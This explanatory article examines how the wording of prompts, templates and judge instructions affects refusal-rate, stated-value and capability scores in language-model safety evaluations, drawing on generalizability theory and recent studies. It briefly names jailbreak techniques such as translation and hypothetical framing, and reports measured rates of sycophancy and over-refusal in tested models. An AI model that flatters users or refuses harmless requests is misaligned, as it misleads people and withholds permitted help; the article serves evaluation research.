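# Paraphrase variance in safety and values evaluations of language models

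## What these evaluations measure and where wording enters

Paraphrase variance is the part of the variance in an evaluation score that comes from choosing among wordings that should be interchangeable. To evaluate a language model, a tester sends it hundreds or thousands of prompts, labels the replies and publishes the score as a percentage. Each prompt could have been worded differently and worked just as well, but models sometimes reply differently to the other wordings.

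In safety testing, developers use these percentages when deciding whether to release a model and which protections to add, and companies use them when choosing which model to buy. Three kinds of score matter most here, and wording affects each one slightly differently.

### Three kinds of score

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. To find out whether a model will help with petty deception, a tester might send it a few hundred requests such as *Write me a fake doctor's note so that I can skip work on Friday* and count the refusals. Each of these requests is an item, meaning one question, request or task in an evaluation, identified by its content rather than its exact words.

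A model that refused everything would score 100% on a count of refused harmful requests, so testers add harmless requests on the same subjects (*What does a doctor's note usually contain?*) and count refusals of those as over-refusals. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines both counts into one score that gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. The developer Anthropic reports the two separately. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones, across 16 policy areas and seven languages.

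A stated value is what a model answers when a tester asks for its opinion, its preference or its choice in a dilemma. An invented example is *A town has money for one project. Should it build a library or a swimming pool?* Such questions have no answer key, so the score might be the share of answers that favour one side, or an average position on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Developers also collect such answers. Anthropic had its model choose between being helpful and measures for the model's own welfare, and found that it picked the welfare measures less often than most earlier models had.

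A dangerous-capability score measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The real items are hazardous, so the examples here are harmless stand-ins. A multiple-choice knowledge question might be *Which ingredient makes bread rise? (A) salt (B) yeast (C) flour (D) water*. In an agent task, the tester might give the model a computer and have it find and fix the bug that crashes a small calculator program. The score is the share of items the model gets right, and developers compare it with thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

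Propensity evaluations, such as tests of refusal rates and stated values, measure what a model tends to do, while capability evaluations measure what it can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals mainly with capability and leaves out propensity. A capability tester may rewrite the prompt until the model performs well, a practice called elicitation, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. But nobody would accept a refusal test in which the tester rewrote the prompt until the model refused more.

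Refusals also affect capability scores. When testers ran Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, it declined many science and security questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Both methods are reasonable, but they produce different scores for the same product.

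### One item, from content to percentage

In the doctor's note example, the content is that a person wants a forged document to get out of work. Someone must then put that content into words. They could write "forged" or "made-up" instead of "fake", open the sentence with "please", or write the request in Korean. Any such rewording meant to keep the meaning is a paraphrase.

Testing software usually inserts the request into a template, fixed text with a placeholder for each item, such as *You are a helpful assistant. Answer the following message in under 200 words.* Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?* (2024), found that three of the best-known benchmarks of the time (MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM) each used a single template per task. A small omission from a template can seriously distort the results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,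 Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried five templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and so many replies were cut off that Messing excluded that template from the main analysis.

The tester then sets how much reasoning the model may do, how long its reply may be, and the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word. These choices are also partly arbitrary. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) capped replies at 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and acknowledge that the cap may cut off a long reply before its harmful part.

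Then a judge, usually another language model but sometimes a simpler classifier, labels the reply, and it too works from written instructions. Some replies are hard to classify as refusals or not, such as *I can't forge a medical document, but most real notes carry a letterhead, a date and a signature.* Zhou and colleagues asked their judge separately whether the response declines or deflects and whether it supplies operationally useful harmful content. A refusal rate and a harmless-response rate are different quantities, even on the same replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the original wording of the requests, the judge labelled 71.4% of replies as refusals and 14.9% as unsafe, so at least 13.7% were neither.

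Evaluators also choose how strictly to grade. Anthropic describes its own grading as deliberately conservative. In one of its test scenarios, the grading flagged many replies in which the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave details on injecting more safely, even when the replies discouraged drug use. Zhou and colleagues also ran a more lenient check, a crude detector that looks for fixed phrases. It labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe, while their model judge found averages of 8 to 13% on the same material.

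Finally, the tester combines the labels into one percentage, first across any repeated runs of an item and then across items, perhaps with weights. Two competent teams could start from the same list of intents and make different choices at every step.

### Four changes that look alike

"Prompt sensitivity" can refer to any of several changes, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others.

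| What the tester changes | Example | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The template | "You are a helpful assistant" becomes "You are an assistant who helps people" | Every item; the judge |
| A single item | "Write me a fake doctor's note" becomes "Make up a doctor's note for me" | The template; the judge |
| The judge's instructions | "Does the reply refuse?" becomes "Does the reply decline?" | The replies themselves |
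| Nothing: the same text goes out again | None | All of the wording |

A new template changes every item at once, so it can raise or lower the whole score. Rewording single items is more likely to change labels in both directions, with one request now refused and another now answered, while the total barely changes. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines this second pattern. It introduces ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts in clusters that keep the intent and vary the phrasing, and finds that an overall false-refusal rate can hide cases where a model accepts one phrasing and rejects a close paraphrase.

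The judge's instructions are the easiest source of wording variation to overlook. The safety part of Messing's study kept the models' replies fixed and varied the prompts that asked judges to rate them. Rewording these prompts made very little difference, but this result doesn't show whether the tested models would have replied differently to a reworded request. The MMLU part of the study had no judge, and the prompt variants went to the tested models.

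Sending the same prompt repeatedly measures run-to-run noise, the variation in a model's answers when the prompt's wording doesn't change. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this noise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes what remains to causes other than word sampling, such as how a provider batches requests. Answers that differ in wording can still receive the same safety label. Zhou and colleagues sent each of 370 harmful requests five times to two models at temperature zero. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but no request moved from safe to unsafe with either model. The noise would be larger at the higher temperatures common in everyday use.

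Some changes to a template are not paraphrases because they give the model different instructions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate rises from 94.67% to 99.53% on its consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) contains safety instructions. The changed score is the intended result. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, varied the surrounding instructions in four ways and found the largest swings with the version that explicitly restricted the model for safety. Results can also depend on whether the template forces the model to answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several older open models refused more often to rate a text's offensiveness when the template did not force an answer, and Llama2-13B refused in 74% of cases. It is debatable whether that change to the template is a paraphrase.

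### What the ± covers

Published scores often carry a margin such as "± 3 points", usually a 95% confidence interval. Suppose a model refuses 360 of 400 requests, or 90%. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the individual labels (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise), here 0.3, by the square root of the number of requests, here 20. This gives a standard error of 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool of requests from which the 400 came. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 87.1% to 92.9%.

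The 95% means that if the tester repeatedly drew 400 fresh requests from the pool and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true refusal rate for the pool. Only the requests would vary between repetitions, not the template or the judge.

If the tester runs the same 400 requests under a second, equally sensible template and the model refuses 82%, the new interval runs from 78.2% to 85.8% and does not overlap the first. Both calculations are correct, because each interval is about the refusal rate under its own template. Quadrupling the number of requests would halve the width of both intervals but leave the eight-point gap unchanged. A larger test can therefore look more certain while depending just as much on one template.

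The usual interval leaves out variation between templates because a standard error is calculated from observed spread, and a tester with hundreds of items but only one template can't observe any spread between templates. If the phrasing of each request is chosen independently, the interval includes some of the variation due to item wording, because differences in phrasing add to the spread between items. It still leaves out the effect of anything the phrasings share, such as one writer's habits or one translation tool.

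Even leaving wording aside, the appropriate interval depends on what it is meant to estimate. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The calculation above gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Other testers hold the questions fixed and measure only how much the score varies between reruns. Messing lists several benchmarks that do this and quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its method of resampling attempts at each problem can make intervals too narrow. When scores vary little between reruns, such an interval can be very narrow while still omitting uncertainty from the choice of questions and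 their wording.

### Ordinary rewording and attacks

Researchers separately study jailbreaks, which are texts people search for because they defeat a model's refusals. An attacker may try hundreds of variants and keep the one that works, which shows whether some text can break the model and how hard it is to find. To test ordinary rewording, the tester instead fixes a few natural phrasings before seeing how the model reacts, then measures how much the score depended on the original choice of wording.

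The same sentence can appear in both kinds of study, since translation and hypothetical framing are both familiar attack techniques and everyday ways of speaking. The studies differ in how they select the text. Zhou and colleagues use both techniques, but they wrote every variant in advance, sent identical text to all five models, and place their work in "evaluation science, not attack research". Artificial Analysis likewise tests common adversarial techniques in a separate component. Mizrahi and colleagues had earlier made the distinction for ordinary benchmarks, separating their paraphrased instructions from the deliberately adversarial ones used in other studies.

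Researchers disagree about how to handle the uncertainty that comes from ordinary rewording. Some treat it like any other measurement error: they run several wordings, estimate how much the score varies between them, and widen the uncertainty interval accordingly. Sceptics reply that much of the apparent effect comes from faulty templates and crude scoring, or is small compared with the errors from judges and the choice of items. Others object to averaging because the worst wording may matter more than the typical one for safety, and the best may matter more for capability. A more basic doubt about evaluations of stated values is that a model may have no opinion independent of how the question is worded, in which case the different wordings don't measure a common quantity.

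## The case for treating wording as measurement error

Someone who reads that a model refuses 80% of harmful requests wants to know how the model treats harmful requests, not how it responds to a particular template. If the tester had written "You are an assistant who helps people" instead of "You are a helpful assistant", the reader would also have accepted the result and drawn the same kind of conclusion. The reader's conclusion therefore covers every template they would have accepted, even though the evidence comes from only one.

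The usual margin of error already treats the test requests as a sample from a larger pool. On the measurement-error view, it should treat the template the same way, because the tester picked one of many suitable templates and another would have given a different percentage. Even if wording effects turn out to be small, this view holds that testers should measure them rather than assume they are zero.

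### Words as a sample

Psychologists had the same argument in the 1970s. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people recognise verbs faster than nouns by showing forty participants the same twenty nouns and twenty verbs, then checking whether the difference in reaction time holds up across participants. This check accounts for variation between people but not between words. If the list happens to include a few unusually easy verbs, every participant will recognise them quickly, and recruiting more participants will only make the result look more like a fact about verbs in general.

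The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Statisticians treat a factor as fixed when they draw conclusions only about the levels they used, and as random when those levels represent a larger population. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains Clark's argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so experimenters who want to draw conclusions about language have to treat the words as random too.

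Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the effect under study did not exist. In extreme cases, a test that allowed only for variation between participants, or only for variation between words, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time when that rate is the usual 5%.

Clark proposed a stricter statistic that counts both kinds of variation together. For a while the *Journal of Memory and Language* made reporting it a standard for publication, but many researchers thought it too conservative. They settled on running two tests, one across participants and one across words, and accepting results that passed both. Barr and colleagues point out that this still produces too many false positives when effects vary widely across both people and words. *The generalizability crisis*, a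 critique of statistical practice across psychology, extends the criticism to tasks and research sites, which few researchers treat as random even when they clearly mean to generalise over them.

In Clark's terms, evaluators usually compute the error bar on a refusal rate by treating the requests as random and the template as fixed, even though the template is also a piece of language.

### Generalizability theory

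Educational testers had meanwhile developed a general method for such problems. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and two colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). An exam mark depends on which version of the exam a student gets, who marks it and on which day, and any of these could have been different. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote the book's starting point, that the score in hand is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose".

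Cronbach and colleagues called the full set of acceptable measurements the universe of admissible observations, and they called each way those measurements could differ a facet. A person's average over this universe is the universe score, which replaces the "true score" of older theories. In a safety evaluation, the language model takes the place of the person, and items, templates and runs are facets. The target quantity, which the score should estimate, is then the model's average over all acceptable items and templates.

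The method starts with a generalizability study, which varies the facets systematically and estimates each one's variance component, the share of total variance that comes from that facet. A decision study then uses those components to calculate how many forms, markers or occasions a future test needs.

Shavelson and Webb illustrate this with a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. With one interviewer and one rater, real differences between survivors would make up only 33% of the relevant variance in scores. With two of each, the figure rises to 56%. The raters largely agreed, but the two interviewers got different information from the same survivor. The study's variance components imply that with two interviewers, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the figure only to about 67%.

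### Evidence from prompts

Language model researchers came to the issue by noticing how much scores moved. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the formatting of prompts. Messing cites their most striking result, a spread of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy from formatting alone. This maximum shows how badly a single format can mislead testers, but not how much a typical change of format moves a score.

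Mizrahi and colleagues made the broader case in 2024. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks using three methods, which produced about 5,000 candidate paraphrases. A human annotator checked every paraphrase and removed those that were incoherent or no longer fitted the task, roughly one in ten for the simple language tasks and one in six for the harder reasoning tasks. That left around 200 wordings per task. The team ran each wording on 100 examples with up to 16 models. They also tested a smaller set of hand-written paraphrases for 14 further tasks and ran a check on OpenAI's models. The full study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million model answers.

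Rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. On a task about homophones, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one wording and the worst under an equivalent one. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement across all the wordings with Kendall's W, which equals 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and approaches 0 as agreement disappears. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 reasoning tasks. With only 100 examples per wording, closely matched models could swap places partly by chance, but a significance test also found differences between wordings on 21 of these 25 tasks. The researchers concluded that testing with one instruction provides very little information about a model's absolute or relative performance. The models they tested are now several generations old.

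A trained model can react differently to equivalent prompts, even though the model itself stays the same, because it has no direct access to their meaning. It converts the text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and uses the result to compute the probability of each possible next word. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) derive an approximate upper limit on how much the log probability of an answer can differ between two prompts. The limit is the distance between the prompts' internal representations, multiplied by how steeply the log probability changes as the representation moves. If the layers pulled equivalent prompts together, the limit would approach zero, but in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance grew from near 0 to about 70. A high limit allows answers to differ but doesn't show that they do. However, when Liu and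 Chu forced the two representations to coincide at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. They also found that the template explained more of the variation in raw output scores than the question did in nine of 11 models. The analysis helps explain the mechanism, but it covers only a single next word and models with at most 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in current safety tests.

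### The variance of an average score

Generalizability theory turns the argument into a formula. Suppose a tester runs N items under each of V templates and repeats every combination R times. Each individual score, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, is then a sum of five parts:

Y = mean + item + wording + (item × wording) + run noise

The mean is the target quantity, the refusal rate over all acceptable items and templates. The item part captures how much more readily the model refuses some requests than others. The wording part is a template's general effect, such as making the model more cautious about everything. The item × wording interaction covers cases where a template affects the response to one request but not to another. The last part is noise between repeated runs.

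Assume that the last four parts are independent of each other and average out to zero over the whole pool. The published score is the average of all N × V × R individual scores. It contains the average of N item effects, V wording effects, N × V interaction effects and N × V × R bits of run noise. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, and the variances of independent parts add up, so:

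Variance of the score = item variance/N + wording variance/V + interaction variance/(NV) + run variance/(NVR)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Adding items shrinks three of the four terms but not the wording term, which doesn't depend on N. With a single template, V is 1, so the full wording variance stays in the score.

If a model refuses 80% of 400 requests, the usual standard error is 2.0 percentage points. If scores under different templates also have a standard deviation of 4 points, the full standard error is the square root of 2² + 4², or about 4.5 points. With 4,000 requests, the usual standard error falls to 0.6 points, but the full one only falls to 4.05. Running each of the original 400 requests under five templates cuts the wording variance from 16 to 3.2 and the full standard error to about 2.7 points.

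| Design | Usual standard error | Full standard error | How often the usual 95% interval contains the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 items, one template | 2.0 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 4,000 items, one template | 0.6 | 4.05 | 24% |
| 400 items, five templates | 2.0 | 2.7 | 86% |

The values in the last column are calculated for errors that follow a bell curve. Making the test ten times larger makes the score only slightly more accurate, but it shrinks the published interval to about a third of its width, so the interval misses the target much more often.

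Real data on judges follow the same arithmetic. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the sources of variance in MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended conversation tasks that a model judge grades. Differences between tasks were the largest source of variance in individual scores, but averaging over 80 tasks divides that variance by 80. A single judge's general leniency or severity doesn't average out, because it affects every task. These differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the final score. A template shared by every item enters the formula in the same way, although its effect may be much smaller.

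The worked example treats the 4-point standard deviation as known, but testers would have to estimate it. If five templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 2.4 to 11.5 points. Shavelson and Webb call the unreliability of such estimates the Achilles heel of the theory. Even run noise can be hard to measure. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent judges the same text repeatedly, but at first 99.8% of the replies were stored copies of earlier ones, which made the noise look like zero.

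The usual 2.0 points also combine item differences, interaction and run noise, since all of them contribute to the spread of labels under one template. Running five templates averages out some of the interaction and run noise as well, so the true figure for that design lies between 2.0 and 2.7. The model also adds the same number of points to a score whatever its level, which can't be right near the ends of the scale. No template can add 4 points to the refusal rate of a language model that already refuses 99% of requests. The formula also assumes that testers draw templates at random from the pool, but in practice they write a few that seem sensible to them.

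How much the wording term matters also depends on the type of decision. Shavelson and Webb distinguish absolute decisions, such as whether a score clears a threshold, from relative ones, such as which of two candidates is better. The template's whole effect counts as error in an absolute decision, but when two models are compared under the same template, an effect that raises both scores equally cancels out. Suppose each model's score has a template standard deviation of 4 points. If the template shifts both scores by the same amount, the difference between them has no template error. If the shifts have a correlation of 0.5, the difference still has a template standard deviation of 4 points. The ranking changes Mizrahi and colleagues found suggest that shifts are often only partly shared.

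Anand applies this reasoning to judges that favour some models over others. When judges graded MT-Bench answers on a scale, a single judge could not reach the conventional reliability standard of 0.8 with any number of items. For a panel of current judges, the ceiling was 0.798, just below that standard. In a separate test where judges compared two answers directly, the ceiling rose to 0.986. So testers can sometimes reduce a shared error by changing how they measure, as well as by averaging over more judges or templates.

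### One template for every item, or a paraphrase for each

In the formula, V counts templates that all the items share. A tester could instead keep the template and reword each request separately, so that each of the N items has its own wording shift. If the shifts are independent, averaging over the items divides their variance by N, as it does the item variance.

Suppose that rewording changes the label on 10% of 400 requests, with changes equally likely in both directions. Forty labels flip, but most flips cancel out, so the typical net change is about six requests (the square root of 40), or 1.6 percentage points. With 4,000 requests, 400 labels flip and the typical net change is 20 requests, or half a point. A shared template that adds 4 points to the score does so regardless of the number of requests.

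Flips of this kind, which the ParaGuard study also found among false refusals, are tolerable for someone who only needs the overall rate. They matter more to a user whose harmless question is refused because of its wording, or to a developer who studies individual refusals to learn what triggers them.

The shifts cancel out only if they are independent, and a tester can easily violate that assumption. Having one language model reword every request, for example, may make them all slightly more polite or formal. Suppose rewording typically moves a request's chance of refusal by 20 percentage points, and the shifts of any two requests have a correlation of 0.04. The average shift then has a standard deviation of about 4 points (20 times the square root of 0.04), even over a huge number of requests. That is as large as the template effect in the worked example, and the tester would have trouble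 spotting such a weak correlation in any one pair of requests.

If each item has only one paraphrase, the tester also can't tell whether the model refused a reworded request because of its content or its wording. To separate the two, the tester has to run the same item under several wordings. This is why Cronbach and colleagues generally recommended crossed designs, in which every item appears under every condition.

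### Messing's framework

Messing has developed this approach furthest for language models, under the name "total evaluation error". The name comes from survey research, where methodologists treat every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. The framework includes the items, prompt variants and repeated runs discussed above, and adds temperature and the model, which may be the judge or the model under test. It also includes interactions between pairs of factors. For example, a judge may be stricter on certain items or under certain instructions.

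Items and prompt variants are random in this statistical model, because the conclusions should hold for other items and prompts that the tester might have drawn. Temperature and judge model are fixed. Messing compares temperature to a dose, and testers usually pick a judge on purpose and don't want to draw conclusions about judges in general. The treatment of judges isn't entirely consistent, though, because the error formula includes a term for differences between them, which widens the interval as if the tester did want to generalise to new judges. Messing acknowledges that this makes the intervals too wide for anyone interested only in a particular panel. In simulations of that case, they contained the right answer 99 to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

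Messing simulated evaluations with known right answers to show what happens when testers leave these terms out. The simulation ran 1,000 evaluations for each test size and compared six ways of calculating a 95% interval, from the usual one to versions that included progressively more of the variance components. As the number of items grew, the usual interval contained the right answer less often, for the reason the worked example gives. Once the interval included enough of the components, adding the rest made almost no difference. These results mainly confirm the algebra, since the simulated data follow the same kind of model as the correction. But Messing found a similar decline in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better.

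In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so correct intervals would have been roughly two to three times as wide. Paraphrasing accounts for only part of this difference. In the safety data, most of the missing error came from the choice of judge. The result is good evidence that the usual standard errors are too small, but weaker evidence about the effect of wording in particular.

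Another of Messing's examples is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The public leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing recalculated the intervals to include differences between tasks and between harnesses, the software that gives an agent its system prompt, tools and working loop. The new intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Harnesses account for only part of that result, and giving an agent different tools is a much bigger change than paraphrasing its prompt, so "prompt variants" is a loose term for harnesses.

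Estimates of wording variance also depend on which wordings the tester includes. Messing requires variants to keep the same task or grading rules, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Under that rule, asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer is a separate design choice. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which also uses generalizability theory, instead treats a basic prompt, a step-by-step prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as samples from a single pool. It argues that prompts contribute little variance compared with other sources. A tester who admits only synonym swaps will usually get a smaller wording variance than one who admits every sensible phrasing. Both estimates can be correct for their own pools, but they are of little use to a reader who doesn't know which wordings were included.

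## The case that wording effects are artefacts or small beside other errors

Estimating wording variance costs money, because every extra template means running the test again, and sceptics doubt that the results are worth it. Some argue that models answer reworded questions in much the same way, and that crude scoring makes the answers look more different than they are. Others accept that wording has some effect but think testers make much larger errors elsewhere, especially when they choose a judge.

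### Correct answers that the scoring missed

Scoring software for multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, without reading a reply. This method can fail when a template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". The model may put nearly all its probability on the word "I", and the score then depends on the tiny probabilities left for the options. Open-ended tests have a similar problem. On NarrativeQA, a reading test based on stories, a common scoring rule gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the answer key has "50 years".

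In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from scoring rules. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared the usual scoring with scoring by a judge model. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and used it to classify whether the reply matched the correct answer.

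On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under probability-based scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. Two older models also became much steadier under the judge, so newer training doesn't explain the result. For one of them, Llama-2, average accuracy also rose from 37% to 56%, which suggests that the usual scoring had missed many correct answers.

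Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured how well the rankings under different templates agreed, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. For four open models, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These figures are coarse because, with four models, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the matching software already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, which suggests that carefully designed rule-based scoring can work well.

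Three students also marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right every time or wrong every time. Hua and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, but it also means that the outcome changed with the template for the other 27%. On GPQA the figure was 48%. Many of those changes must have cancelled out, since the overall scores barely moved. The study gives good reason to distrust large swings in accuracy from older benchmarks, but it doesn't show that individual answers are insensitive to wording.

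### Without an answer key

Part of this argument also applies to safety tests, where detecting refusals by phrases such as "I can't" is equivalent to rigid answer matching. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a study of six frontier models in which keyword scoring would have created or reversed five findings because it mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. The post also describes a joint exercise in which testing institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same school maths problems on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how long they allowed replies to be.

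But replacing the rules with a judge helps less with safety tests. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study only had to compare a reply with a known answer, and a refusal test has no known answer. To test how much this matters, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote five versions of judge instructions that human annotators considered equivalent and gave them to five judge models across 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

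Kappa was 0.89 when the researchers repeated the same instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered it to 0.69 for judges that checked whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, and to between 0.26 and 0.39 for judges of more subjective qualities, such as whether a reply was interesting. People who rated answers under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Judges with an answer key reached only 0.47, but they marked from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes or no. None of these judges assessed safety. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that judge-scored benchmarks without verifiable answers can produce confident rankings that are mostly noise.

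Refusals probably fall between these cases, because a judge can easily recognise a flat refusal but not always a partial one. For stated values, much depends on the answer format. If the model answers in free text, the judge has to interpret its position. If it has to pick one of four options, a judge can usually identify the choice without knowing any correct answer, so better scoring should remove the same artefacts as in a knowledge test. Some values studies do find small wording effects.

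There is another reason for caution about values. If a model has learned that yeast makes bread rise, that knowledge favours the same answer under any template. The model may have nothing comparable to keep its answers consistent on a question about libraries and swimming pools. Its answers would then change with the wording even if they were scored accurately. The low stability on GPQA, where a small model often has to guess, is compatible with this.

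### Judges, benchmarks and scaffolds

Messing provides the main numerical evidence that other errors are larger than wording effects. The safety data come from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and violent crime. Three judge models rated 141 items eight times under each combination of five instruction versions and three temperatures. The 50,760 ratings cost about $12 in total.

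Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the wording of their instructions for under 0.5%. The interaction between wording and judge, where a phrase makes one judge stricter but not another, added 12.4%. The judges agreed on most items and differed mainly on a small group of borderline replies. More capable judges still disagreed about particular items. With three frontier models as judges, this disagreement made up 60.6% of the variance in single ratings, compared with 23.8% for the original, more mixed panel.

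Sceptics can't use the 0.5% as evidence about rewording requests, because only the judge's instructions varied. The MMLU data are more relevant. Messing varied the templates sent to the tested models, and the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A tester with a fixed budget and only a sample of questions would therefore gain more from adding questions than from adding templates. But Messing had a language model write the rewordings and regards the estimates as lower bounds, since people writing independently would probably produce more varied prompts.

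The small share also depends on treating the questions as a sample. Messing simulated testers measuring a model's accuracy on a fixed pool of 200 questions. Once the testers had used every question, estimates from a single template stopped improving, and repeated runs hardly helped. Spreading the same budget over several templates halved the error. When the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, even a modest wording effect can be a large part of the uncertainty that remains.

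The LessWrong study ran four safety benchmarks on six models, either directly or through one of three scaffolds. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a task into pieces and combining the answers. Across 62,808 observations, the choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.4%.

Neither figure measures paraphrasing, and the comparison weakens the measurement-error view less than it seems to, because the benchmarks covered different properties, including social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model can do well on one and badly on the other without any measurement error. The difference is a problem only when someone combines the results into a single safety score or treats one benchmark as a measure of safety in general.

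The 0.4% also hides large effects in opposite directions. One scaffold reduced Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, and these changes nearly cancel in the average. Wording effects could cancel across models in the same way, so a small main effect in a pooled analysis offers little reassurance to someone testing a single model.

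The study's results on answer format support the sceptics better. Five models gave safe answers to 83.0% of social bias questions in multiple-choice form and to 99.2% of the same questions when they answered in their own words. For sycophancy, the safe share rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. A tester who averages over ten multiple-choice templates would still miss a difference this large.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

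Messing's low figure for judge wording doesn't hold everywhere. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled all the replies under 12 instructions, arranged in four groups of three. Instructions within a group differed only in surface wording, while those in different groups could differ in whether they gave the judge an expert persona or told it to assess a reply claim by claim.

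For each model, Zhang found the group with the widest gap between the highest and lowest harmful-response rates. These gaps averaged 10.8 points, ranging from 2.1 for GPT-4.1 to 20.1 for DeepSeek V3. Because these are the widest gaps, two randomly chosen wordings would usually differ by less. The average is still large for changes as slight as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". The models at the top and bottom of the safety ranking stayed there under all the instructions, but several in the middle changed places.

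Most of the variation came from copyright requests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 judge instructions, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average rate for all six models varied. The instructions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition is hard to apply to song lyrics, and small changes in phrasing may have determined how the judge applied it.

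This helps explain the difference from Messing's result. About 94% of the ratings in the AILuminate data were "safe", and most items were clear enough for every judge to agree. Messing's rewordings also stayed close to one another. Judge wording probably matters little when the replies are clear, but a great deal when the grading rule leaves it unclear how to grade a common type of reply. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions gave the more accurate rate.

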